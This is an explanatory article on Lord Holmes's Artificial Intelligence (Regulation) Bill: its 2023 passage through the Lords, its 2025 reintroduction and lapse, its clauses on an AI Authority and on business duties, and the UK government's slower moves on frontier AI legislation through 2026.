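# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and its 2025 reintroduction under Labour

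## How the bill fell in 2024 and came back in March 2025

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a proposed UK law that would set up a national AI Authority and put general principles for the use of AI into statute. Its author, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, first introduced it in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when the 2024 general election ended that Parliament. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, with Labour in government. It did not get past first reading, the formal introduction of a bill without debate, and lapsed when the parliamentary session closed in April 2026.

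Holmes, a former Paralympic swimmer who won nine gold medals, has sat in the Lords since 2013. Much of his work there concerns technology. He has also advised technology companies, and he declared this interest each time he introduced the bill.

### Why bills like this one seldom become law

Holmes is not a minister, so his is a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer brings without government backing. It has to pass the same stages as any other bill. First reading is followed by second reading, a debate on the bill's general principles. Members can then amend the text at committee and report stages, before third reading, the last stage in that House. According to the Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022), a bill that starts in the Lords then needs an MP to adopt it in the Commons, where it goes through every stage again. Any change there sends it back to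 the Lords, and both Houses must agree on the text before it can receive royal assent and become law.

The Lords rarely blocks private members' bills. Peers seldom force a vote on one at second reading, and they do not usually talk one out by speaking until its time runs out. The Commons is harder to get through. It normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for these bills, opponents do talk them out, and a bill from the Lords tends to arrive late and queue behind those that MPs have started. A bill that involves new public spending also needs a "money resolution", which only the government can move, so ministers can stop such a bill by not moving one. Holmes's bill would involve spending because it would create a public body.

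MPs and peers introduced more than 2,500 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, 110 became law, and only five of those began in the Lords. Official figures republished on the website Parallel Parliament show that peers introduced 338 such bills from the 2016–17 session to the one that began in 2022, which was unfinished when the figures were compiled. Of these, 33 reached the Commons and two became law.

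Backbenchers know their bills are unlikely to become law, but the Institute for Government points out that many introduce them anyway to make the case for changing the law and to influence government policy.

### The 2023 bill in the Lords

Holmes introduced the first version of the bill on 22 November 2023, two weeks after that session's King's Speech, in which the government lists the laws it plans to bring. About three weeks earlier, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. Holmes thought the summit was a success but found the government's next steps odd. He later told the Lords that ministers had followed it with "only a voluntary code" and had not legislated on the AI already affecting people's lives.

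The government had deliberately chosen not to legislate. Its March 2023 white paper set out principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. In Computer Weekly's *Lord Holmes*, an interview about the 2023 bill, Holmes dismissed this as "wait and see" and said it was not good enough while AI was already doing harm. But he had taken many of his own principles from the white paper. At second reading on 22 March 2024, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023) reproduces along with the other stages, he argued that principles good enough for a white paper were good enough for the statute book. He and the government disagreed over whether the principles should have legal force and over what to do in areas that no regulator covers. Holmes used a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do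 nowt", to argue that ministers had left themselves able to observe but not to act.

The bill then skipped committee stage, which normally follows second reading. It was due to go to a committee of the whole House, but by 24 April no peer had proposed an amendment or asked to speak there. Holmes therefore moved to discharge the order of commitment, the instruction that sends a bill to committee, and the House agreed. That left only third reading, on 10 May 2024.

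At third reading the minister, Viscount Camrose, gave the fullest account of the Conservative position. He said the government did not support the bill and that its non-statutory approach was "still the right one" for now, though he did not rule out a new law later. Regulators had just published accounts of what they were doing about AI. His department was building a team to watch for risks that cut across sectors, and planned a steering committee to help the regulators work together. The government had also committed up to £2 million to a pilot service to advise firms whose products fell under several regulators. When Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain was losing the lead Sunak had claimed for it, Camrose replied that it was better to understand the risks in each sector before legislating than to bring in a blanket law.

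Labour, then in opposition, was warmer. Lord Leong welcomed "the principles behind the Bill" and said a Labour government would urgently bring in binding regulation. But he also said that the purpose, form and extent of any regulation would need further debate, so this was not a promise to Holmes. He focused on the danger from the most powerful models, a narrower concern than that of Holmes's bill. Still, the motion went through, and Parallel Parliament's record of the day ends, "Bill passed and sent to the Commons."

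Sunak called a general election twelve days later, and the bill fell with the Parliament. It had not begun any stage in the Commons.

The bill had cleared the Lords before it fell, though some later accounts leave this out. *AI Regulations for the UK?*, by Whittaker at the law firm Burges Salmon, mentions only the first and second readings, which gives the impression that the bill stalled halfway through its first House. In fact it got further than about nine in ten Lords private members' bills in the official figures. That may have been a modest achievement, because peers passed it without a vote or line-by-line scrutiny, and the Lords lets most such bills through if they get the time. Holmes writes in *Our data, our decisions, our AI future* that the election stopped the bill "in its tracks", which is true. But without an election it would probably have died a few months later in the Commons,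 where a government that opposed it controlled both the timetable and the money resolution.

### The return, and Holmes's reasons for it

Holmes reintroduced the bill on the afternoon of 4 March 2025. He declared an interest as adviser to a company called Socially Recruited, and the House gave the bill its first reading without debate. He made his case for it outside the chamber, in a report published the week before and in comments to the press.

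The trade magazine Computing ran its story, *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, the same day. He told the magazine that the party that won the election had promised binding regulation and had since changed tack, "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". The magazine took a similar view, writing that the government had put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner" the week before.

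A few days later Holmes put it more drily to the Press Association, the national news agency, saying that Labour had promised AI regulation in its manifesto and again in the 2024 King's Speech, "and since then all has gone quiet". LBC's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’* (2025), which carried the agency's report on 10 March, also mentions two events from the month before. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration, saying the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out harder questions about national safety. The government had also renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The change came with a shift towards crime and national security, and the department responsible said the institute would no longer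 focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

The agency's report attributes the point about the Paris refusal to Holmes, but the concern about the institute to unnamed technology experts. Holmes discussed both himself in the article about a week after the bill's introduction. He wrote that the institute's new name signalled a shift towards cyber security and away from a broader idea of safety that included AI's effects on society. He also saw a growing reluctance among ministers to do much until they had "squared it with the US".

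These reasons for a statute are not equally strong. The Paris declaration was not binding, and signing it would not have changed British law. Renaming an institute that tests models does not change what a recruiter or a bank may do with AI, which is the sort of use Holmes's bill is mostly about. Holmes could fairly cite both events as signs of the government's attitude, but someone could regret both and still think his bill was a bad one. The silence on legislation is directly relevant to his case, but the law Labour had promised was aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. Even if ministers had brought it in on time, Holmes would still not have had the law he wanted for the rest of the economy.

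According to the Hansard Society's guide, peers are well advised to introduce a private member's bill at the beginning of a session, when there is most time left to debate it. Holmes did so in 2023, but in 2025 he waited until the session was almost eight months old and introduced the bill just after the Paris summit and his own report. This was poor timing for getting a law passed, and the main purpose may well have been to embarrass a government that had gone quiet, though Holmes himself spoke of action "taken now".

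### First reactions

Computing covered the bill sympathetically, and Computer Weekly published Holmes's own argument for it. Lawyers who wrote notes for their clients were interested but did not expect it to pass. Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025), dated 14 March, gave it "an uncertain future despite passing its first reading", though bills hardly ever fail at that stage. More usefully, the firm pointed out that the bill sat awkwardly with a government that had just published a plan for growth through AI and had declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Clyde & Co also thought the bill decidedly light compared with the European Union's AI Act, so the poor fit was not mainly due to the bill being strict.

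Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an update of 26 March, made the common argument that bills like Holmes's rarely become law but can start a debate and so influence government legislation. Whittaker said much the same. Wiggin's *Bill regulating AI re-introduced to Parliament* contrasts Holmes's call to legislate with "the Government's current strategy" of leaving a "pro-innovation" approach to existing regulators. That policy and its name came from the Conservatives, but eight months after Labour took office, the description still matched the law as it stood.

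A government spokesperson told the Press Association, in its report of 10 March, that ministers remained "committed to bringing forward legislation" that would allow the country to realise the benefits of AI safely. They were still refining their proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". The spokesperson gave no date and did not indicate what the legislation would contain. The spokesperson also did not mention Holmes's bill, whereas Camrose had told Holmes he did not support it.

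### What became of the 2025 bill

The bill made no further progress after its reintroduction. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only one stage, the first reading on 4 March 2025. Other peers' bills did progress in the same session. In December 2025 the Leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, listed those that had reached second reading. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2025), includes a bill on the safety of lithium-ion batteries that was already in committee.

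The 2025 bill's late start is the likelier reason it did not get a second reading, even though the session ran for nearly fourteen months after Holmes introduced it. A sponsor has to negotiate the date of second reading with the Government Whips Office, but a Conservative government that did not support the 2023 bill let it have a second reading within four months. This suggests that the whips were not the cause in 2025, or at least not the only one.

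He kept campaigning for the bill during that time. On 3 February 2026 Holmes (2026) launched a one-page case for it at an event in the Lords, where speakers included representatives of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and the Institute of Directors. UK Parliament's *1st prorogation of the 59th Parliament* (2026) dates the break between sessions from 29 April to 12 May 2026. The government can carry some of its own bills over to the next session, but the Hansard Society explains that a private member's bill that starts in the Lords cannot be carried over. The 2025 bill therefore lapsed, without any peer having spoken or voted against it.

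In June 2026 the tracker page Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* (2025) still listed the bill as "currently before Parliament". Asplen-Taylor's petition, *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, was also still collecting signatures that month. It had 36 and needed 10,000 for a government reply.

The new session opened on 13 May 2026. Instead of starting with a bill, Holmes opened a one-hour Lords debate on 4 June on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI law, meaning one set of rules for the whole economy. In the Westminster Brief transcript, he calls for such a bill "now" but does not mention a third attempt of his own. Another peer in the debate had hoped to give AISI a legal footing through a private member's bill, but lost out in the ballot that decides which peers go first. Once the winners have introduced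 their bills, any peer can introduce one on any sitting day, so Holmes can introduce his again.

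## What the bill would do, and what changed from 2023

Holmes appears to have changed almost nothing when he brought the bill back. Whittaker wrote that it "remains the same" as in November 2023, and other summaries of the 2025 bill describe the same provisions. The one likely difference is the year in the short title, which is 2024 in the 2023 text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and 2025 in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025), an entry in an online policy tracker. Holmes (2025), in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, reprinted the whole text with the old year a week before he reintroduced it.

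This means Holmes did not use the time between the two bills to answer the objections peers had raised in 2024. He had told them he drew the definition of AI "deliberately broadly" and that they should debate it, but the 2023 bill skipped committee stage, where they could have done so. Criticisms of that bill therefore also apply to the 2025 version.

### The AI Authority

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to create the AI Authority, and it lists eleven functions for the new body. The Authority would ensure that existing regulators take account of AI and align their approaches, and it would look for gaps in their responsibilities. It would also coordinate a review of existing law, such as product safety and privacy law, and evaluate how well the whole regulatory framework works. It would monitor AI risks across the economy and look out for new trends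 in the technology. Its other functions are to support test schemes for new products, accredit independent AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote rules that work alongside those of other countries.

At second reading, Holmes told peers that he wanted a small body that would look across the other regulators, not a "huge, cumbersome regulator" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). Lord Ranger, a fellow Conservative, thought the list of functions overambitious and said the Authority would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources" to carry them out. The clause specifies no budget or staff, so it does not settle how large the Authority would need to be. It also gives the Authority no power to instruct regulators or demand information from them, although the Authority is supposed to "ensure" that they act consistently. Any such power would have to come from the regulations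 that set up the Authority.

The bill does not define the "relevant regulators" either. When Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, asked about this, Holmes conceded that the word "relevant" was doing "quite heavy lifting". He said he meant all the economic regulators and any other regulator in a sector where AI is developed or used, which by now must be nearly all of them. Nicole Simpson, writing for Whittaker's law firm, Burges Salmon, had noticed in 2023 that the bill also included a duty to make regulators "take account" of AI without defining that phrase.

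The search for gaps is probably the most useful of the eleven functions, since the Authority could do it without power over anyone. Lord Young, another Conservative, said he had looked through the government's white paper for a list of Britain's regulators and what each one regulates, but found none. He wanted to keep this function even if the rest of the bill failed.

Under clause 3, the Authority would also work with regulators to build regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers under supervision. Tests would have to be small and have a clear objective. Holmes took the idea from the financial technology sandbox that Britain launched in 2016, and told peers that more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it. He seems to have taken the wording from finance too. The sandboxes would be open to "authorised firms", firms that need authorisation, and technology companies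 working with firms that carry out "regulated activities". This suits banking, but a company selling software in a field that needs no licence would seem to qualify only if it had a regulated firm as a partner or client.

Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement and to consult people on how best to do it. Holmes called this probably the most important clause in the bill. He pointed to Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, an experiment in public consultation, and said government consultations should draw millions of responses. The bill would not require the Authority to publish what it heard or act on it.

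### Principles that bind only the Authority

Clause 2 contains fourteen principles. The first five come from the Conservative government's white paper: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Three more concern businesses, which should be open about their use of AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law. Another five are about AI itself, which should, for example, be "inclusive by design" and meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people. The last principle is that any burden on people or businesses should be proportionate to its benefits.

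However, the clause requires only that the AI Authority "have regard to" these principles, which means taking them into account. It places no duty on businesses, although Clyde & Co told its clients that businesses would have to adhere to the first five. A company that tested its AI carelessly would not be in breach of clause 2. Existing regulators would not have to consider the principles either, though the Authority could try to persuade them to. On this point the Conservative government's plan went further than the bill. Camrose, the minister, told peers that he expected to put regulators under a statutory duty to have due regard to the white paper's principles after a trial period without one.

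In his 2025 report, Holmes expects more of clause 2 than it could deliver. One of the report's eight cases is a benefit claimant whose universal credit has stopped, possibly because of an algorithm's mistake, and who cannot find out why or appeal. Holmes offers only clause 2 of his bill as a remedy, because it would put contestability and redress "on a statutory basis". But the clause would give the claimant no right to an explanation or an appeal, and would place no duty on the benefits department. The Authority would have to bear redress in mind but would not provide it itself. Holmes also mentions a separate bill by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones on automated decisions in the public sector, which is much closer to the claimant's problem.

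### Duties on businesses

Clauses 4 and 5 would place obligations on businesses once ministers had made the necessary regulations. Under clause 4, "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" would have to designate an AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias. The officer would also have to ensure that the data the business used was unbiased, but only "so far as reasonably practicable". The first duty has no such limit, so on paper an officer would be answerable for biased results that no reasonable check could have caught.

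Holmes said the officer was "not a person but a role", which someone in a start-up could combine with another job. Camrose still thought it too soon to require one, even for developers of the most capable systems, and said the requirement could quickly become burdensome for most uses of AI. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, thought officers were one of the best things in the bill. The head of an association of privacy professionals had told her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of people trained for such work.

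Clause 4 would also amend the Companies Act 2006 so that company reports cover any use of AI and name the AI officer. It would change a provision on the strategic reports of quoted companies, broadly those with shares listed on a major exchange, so the requirement would not apply to most small firms.

Under clause 5, anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent for this material and had complied with copyright law. The clause makes no exception for students or academic researchers, and it leaves open whether a company that trained its model abroad would have to comply.

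Holmes told the Lords that artists and writers wanted to take part in AI in a "consented, negotiated, paid-for manner", and that his bill would bring this about. But the bill does not mention payment, as Lord Freyberg pointed out in the debate, and clause 5(2) would let ministers treat consent as "implied (opt-out)", so a developer could assume an artist had agreed unless the artist objected. This is awkward for Holmes, whose 2025 report sets out creators' complaints about a government plan for an opt-out, including that it would be very time-consuming and perhaps technically impossible to use. Copyright law would still offer some protection, because developers would also have to obey it, and Holmes says it allows mining of protected work without permission only for non-commercial research. But clause 5 would not stop the government from relaxing that law.

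The rest of clause 5 would require suppliers of anything "involving AI" to give customers clear labels, "health warnings" and a chance to refuse consent in advance. It would also require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to open their processes and systems to auditors accredited by the Authority. Both duties follow the words "any person involved in training AI must", which makes the clause ungrammatical. A strict reading might limit the duties to companies that train AI. Osborne Clarke treats them as separate duties on suppliers and users, which is surely what Holmes meant, since hardly any user of AI trains it.

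Lord Ranger objected to the health warnings because he thought they would damage trust in AI. Camrose objected that nobody had yet shown that labelling technology worked at scale. This is a good argument against making companies put a hidden mark on every AI-generated picture, but a supplier needs no new technology to tell customers that a product uses AI.

All these duties depend on what counts as AI. Clause 7 defines it as technology for "programming or training" a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and then make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI. Chris Holmes' *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published on his website, describes the definition as broadly aligned with the OECD's. Simpson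 thought the two were different, with some reason. The OECD's definition requires a system to infer for itself how to produce its results. Holmes's could also cover software that follows rules written by a person, including much ordinary office software, if someone decided that the rules approximated cognitive abilities.

### How much ministers would decide

The bill would come into force on the day it passed, but with very little immediate effect. The Companies Act change is the only duty on businesses written directly into law. Under the bill, ministers "must" make regulations to create the Authority, and more regulations to require AI officers and everything in clause 5, but there is no deadline. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the bill as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector,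 which would be almost entirely true at first.

Ministers could also change much of what Parliament had passed. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) called the 2023 version "a framework bill". The committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power, warned that ministers could rewrite the Authority's functions, the principles and the definition of a sandbox, and could even dissolve the Authority. It told the House these were "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill", but acknowledged that peers who draft their own bills do not have the government's lawyers to help them.

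A minister would have to consult before dissolving the Authority or changing the principles, and both Houses of Parliament would then have to approve. Other regulations, including those on AI officers, would stand unless either House voted them down. Regulations applying to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland would have to go before the relevant devolved legislature, but the bill does not give that legislature a vote.

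Clause 8 also allows regulations to create offences and impose fines. Both Houses would have to approve these regulations, but the clause sets no maximum penalty and does not specify which breaches could become offences. The committee did not comment on this power, although it arguably gives ministers more discretion than the power to redefine a sandbox.

There is a case for such a thin bill. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, praised its simplicity, telling peers that complexity was making regulation unworkable. Holmes compared it with the EU's 892-page AI Act and argued that British courts could develop the law case by case. But judges need duties to interpret, and most of this bill's duties would be in regulations that nobody has written and that a later minister could replace.

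### A small recruiter under the bill

Suppose a recruitment agency with ten staff pays for software to rank CVs for employers. The agency did not build the software and cannot see how it works. The software would very likely count as AI under the bill because it interprets data and recommends candidates, and the agency would be a business that uses AI.

Under clause 4 the agency would have to name an AI officer, probably its owner, who would have to ensure that the ranking was unbiased. In practice this would mean asking the software company for test results and checking whether groups such as women or older applicants were consistently ranked lowest. The officer could fix problems in the agency's own data, such as job descriptions that put some people off, but not in the data used to train the software.

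The software company would be responsible for the record of training data. The agency might be too if it handed over its past hiring decisions to improve the rankings, because it could then be "involved in training AI". The agency would also have to let accredited auditors in. Clause 5 does not specify how often audits could happen or who would pay for them, and it does not limit them to systems that use AI. For a business of this size, audits could cost far more than giving the owner another title.

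The agency would also have to label its service, but for its customers, the employers, not for the applicants. Holmes told the Lords that anybody "subject to" a service using AI would see a clear label, yet under the wording of clause 5 a rejected applicant might never learn that software had ranked the CVs. A company that used the same software to fill its own vacancies would have no customer to inform.

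Holmes's report also includes the case of a job seeker, for which he cites the Authority, the principles and the AI officer rather than clause 5. At second reading he asked where people could go if an AI system wrongly kept them off a shortlist. Under his bill they would still have to bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010. The Authority might identify the lack of a better remedy as a gap, but it could not hear their complaint.

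Critics are therefore right that the bill's text covers every business that uses AI. The same agency would need an AI officer even if it used a chatbot only to draft emails. Holmes replied that proportionality ran through all the principles in clause 2, so nobody could apply them in a burdensome way, and that the AI officer's role must be subject to it too. Clause 2(1)(d) does set out a sensible test, which weighs the cost of a rule against the risk to consumers and others and considers whether the rule improves Britain's international competitiveness. But like the other principles, it binds only the Authority, and ministers would write the rules for the agency. They would have to consult the Authority first but could ignore its advice.

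Clause 4 also does not clearly allow ministers to exempt small firms. They can amend the officer's duties, but "any business" must have an officer. Clause 5 is more flexible because its regulations may "make different provision for different cases". A reasonable minister could probably keep the cost to the agency low by making the officer's duties light and audits rare. The bill would be easier to defend if it required this, or exempted small businesses whose use of AI carries little risk.

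### Nothing specific to the most powerful models

The bill has no special rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, which were the focus of Labour's promised law. It would not require developers to get a licence to build one or to let the government test it before release. Nor does it impose stricter duties on models above a set level of computing power or ability. Computing noted that the bill focuses on how AI already affects people's daily lives.

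The general duties would still cover these developers, and the record of training data might be hardest for them to produce because they use so much material. Auditors could also inspect their systems. But the principle that businesses should test AI "thoroughly and transparently" binds only the Authority. If the Authority thought a new model was dangerous, it could report the risk, but the bill gives it no power to delay the release.

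Some of the bill's supporters wanted it to do much more. At second reading, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax quoted a call by leading Western and Chinese scientists for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Holmes's bill would not create a register. Fairfax strongly applauded it, but said it might "be able to be improved".

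## Labour's promised frontier AI bill and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Holmes's bill does not single out those models and would apply to every business that uses AI, including a recruitment agency that buys software to rank CVs. Labour's frontier AI bill would apply only to a few developers, most of them foreign, and would not affect such an agency. Parliament could pass both laws because they barely overlap.

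Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a note by the Bird & Bird lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond. The code would require AI companies to share their test data with the government, tell it if they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests with independent oversight. Sunak's Conservative government had also said it would consider binding measures on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems in some circumstances, though it had no plans to introduce any soon.

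### A short bill that kept getting later

The pledge had softened by the time the King read it out on 17 July 2024. In *The King's Speech 2024*, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would impose duties on developers of the most powerful models. In the sentence before, it said it "will legislate" on employment rights, for which it had a named bill ready. In *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), Reuters counted more than 35 bills in the programme but no specific law on AI. The press had expected an "AI Bill", but Deniston and colleagues found no details of one in the background notes either. They thought a government less than two weeks old had perhaps not had time to work them out.

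Ministers then planned a short bill that would have required AI companies to hand over their large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for testing by AISI. The institute already tested such models, but only with the companies' agreement. Drafting this bill was a much smaller job than writing rules for the whole economy, and ministers expected to have a draft by the end of 2024.

They missed that date. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites three Labour sources who said the bill would not appear until at least summer 2025. Donald Trump's new administration opposed AI regulation, and ministers had become reluctant to do anything that might put off investors, particularly American technology firms. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note published two days after Holmes reintroduced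 his bill, also attributes the delay to geopolitics. It adds that American states were still passing their own AI laws, so the UK would be aligning with the White House rather than the whole country.

The worry about Washington was a better reason to delay Labour's bill than to oppose Holmes's. A duty to hand over models would have fallen mostly on American companies, which could complain to their own government or delay releasing their products in Britain. Most of the duties in Holmes's bill would fall on businesses operating in Britain.

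In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. Peers had spent much of that spring fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission, and promising to address this in a later bill helped ministers get their data legislation through. But the promise also tied a fairly simple measure on testing to the bitter dispute over copyright. The larger bill would have been closer to Holmes's, whose clause 5 also deals with training data, though nobody suggested that it would create an AI Authority or put duties on every business that uses AI.

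On 21 July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the government was preparing the consultation that a spokesperson had promised in March. On 17 November Baroness Lloyd, another minister in the technology department, declined to give a date. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, short or comprehensive.

### What the Action Plan wanted from regulators

Ministers moved faster on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. On regulation, Clifford mainly wanted existing regulators to help firms adopt AI. He recommended that the government fund them to build up expertise and that departments tell the regulators they oversee to allow for safe innovation. He also wanted regulators to set up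 sandboxes in priority sectors and report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI.

Clifford suggested that if this proved too slow, the government could consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could license AI product trials that set aside a particular sector's rules. Like Holmes's AI Authority, this body would work across all the existing regulators, but it would look for rules that hold products back rather than gaps in public protection.

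The government accepted most of the plan's recommendations on regulation in full, according to written evidence to Parliament from the consultancy Handley Gill. In its response, the government also promised to "set out its approach on AI regulation" and to secure a competitive copyright regime. Handley Gill complained that neither the plan nor the response mentioned human rights. The criticism is fair, although a plan for economic growth was unlikely to set out what people could do about unfair automated decisions.

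In the Lords on 5 June 2025, Holmes asked the government a question about the plan. By then, his own bill had gone three months without a second reading.

In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox in which firms would test AI products in real markets while the authorities temporarily relaxed particular rules. The proposal resembles Clifford's fallback and goes further than clause 3 of Holmes's bill, which provides for sandboxes but not for suspending rules. Ministers also followed up with 19 regulators by letter in January 2026. The letters could not change the regulators' legal duties, but Holmes's proposed Authority would have no power to instruct regulators either.

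The government included sandbox powers in its Regulating for Growth Bill. Two years after promising to place requirements on AI developers, it was legislating to make AI products easier to try out, but still had no bill to require their testing. The two aims are compatible, and a well-run sandbox can show a regulator which safeguards work. But ministers' choice to legislate for sandboxes first suggests that these were the higher priority.

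### The Joint Committee's call for an AI bill

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and gave AI a more prominent place in government. Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July, with the right to attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was then finishing an inquiry it had begun a year earlier. It had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, and had questioned Narayan at one of them in February.

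The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. Much like Holmes, it argues that many laws and regulators cover some of the harm AI can do, but no single body coordinates them, and the resulting gaps leave people without redress. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee called for "a dedicated AI Bill" and a new regulator.

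That bill would be much tougher than Holmes's. The committee's summary of its proposals, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a law that sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and requires approval in advance for other high-risk systems. The regulator could set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. People could also take their concerns to it, including job applicants whom software had wrongly rejected. Anyone using a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose that they were using it, which would also help job applicants, since the labels in Holmes's clause 5 might never reach them.

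The committee also disagrees with Holmes about who should be responsible, and would set each company's duties according to its role in the supply chain. It argues that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves the user responsible for the designer's mistakes. Large developers can then pass liability on to smaller firms that cannot spot the risk. The committee was criticising existing law, but the same criticism applies to Holmes's clause 4, which would make a ten-person agency answerable for bias in software it cannot inspect.

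It also addressed the subject of Labour's original pledge. The committee pointed out that regulators cannot test a model before its release or stop the release if the risk is too great, and that AISI has no statutory powers. Its bill would therefore cover the subjects of both Holmes's bill and the frontier AI bill. That makes it more complete than either, but probably harder to get through Parliament, given that ministers had failed to produce even the short bill on testing.

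The government replied six days after its two-month deadline. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the response, published on 20 November, emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. This is again point-of-use regulation, and it seems to rule out a single regulator for now.

### AI developers and the cyber security bill

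Meanwhile, the government had begun to use another bill to address the risks from powerful models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

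Narayan (2026) gave a partial answer in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. The minister said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against AI-enabled attacks and "loss of control", when an AI system escapes human oversight. This included how organisations could report near misses. In the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also told AI companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. This was only a request, because no British law then let the government stop them.

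The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest measure to help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happened and prevent them from happening again. The government would later consult industry and set detailed rules through secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, gives a far more alarming account, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and penalise them if they refused.

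These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a power to investigate why an AI system failed is little use without access to the system. The more important limit is which developers the bill covers. Smith explains that a model's developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses the model. The powers therefore appear to depend on who the customers are. A model that no essential service used would seem to fall outside them, however dangerous it was, whereas Labour's short bill would have covered a model because it was powerful. In practice the difference may be smaller, since hospitals and power companies are likely to buy from the same few developers that Labour had in mind.

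Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and must not scare off their developers. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. This is a serious objection to any frontier law. But the UK had no AI act when those delays happened, so other laws or commercial choices must explain them, and the gap between the UK and the EU is not very large. Smith also complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause. But the bill could still be amended at the end of November, when the government said it would table another amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

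MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think the government had done enough. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), agreed three weeks after the amendment appeared and published on 18 November, states that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of any power to halt a release, and of a legal right of access to models, which the short bill of 2024 was supposed to provide.

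Narayan's October statement inadvertently supports the committee's position on access. The minister told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The effort succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's latest model, among others. But the need for weeks of talks suggests that access was not secure. A statute would strengthen the government's negotiating position, though it could not guarantee access because, as the committee notes, most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

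### Burnham's international agreement first

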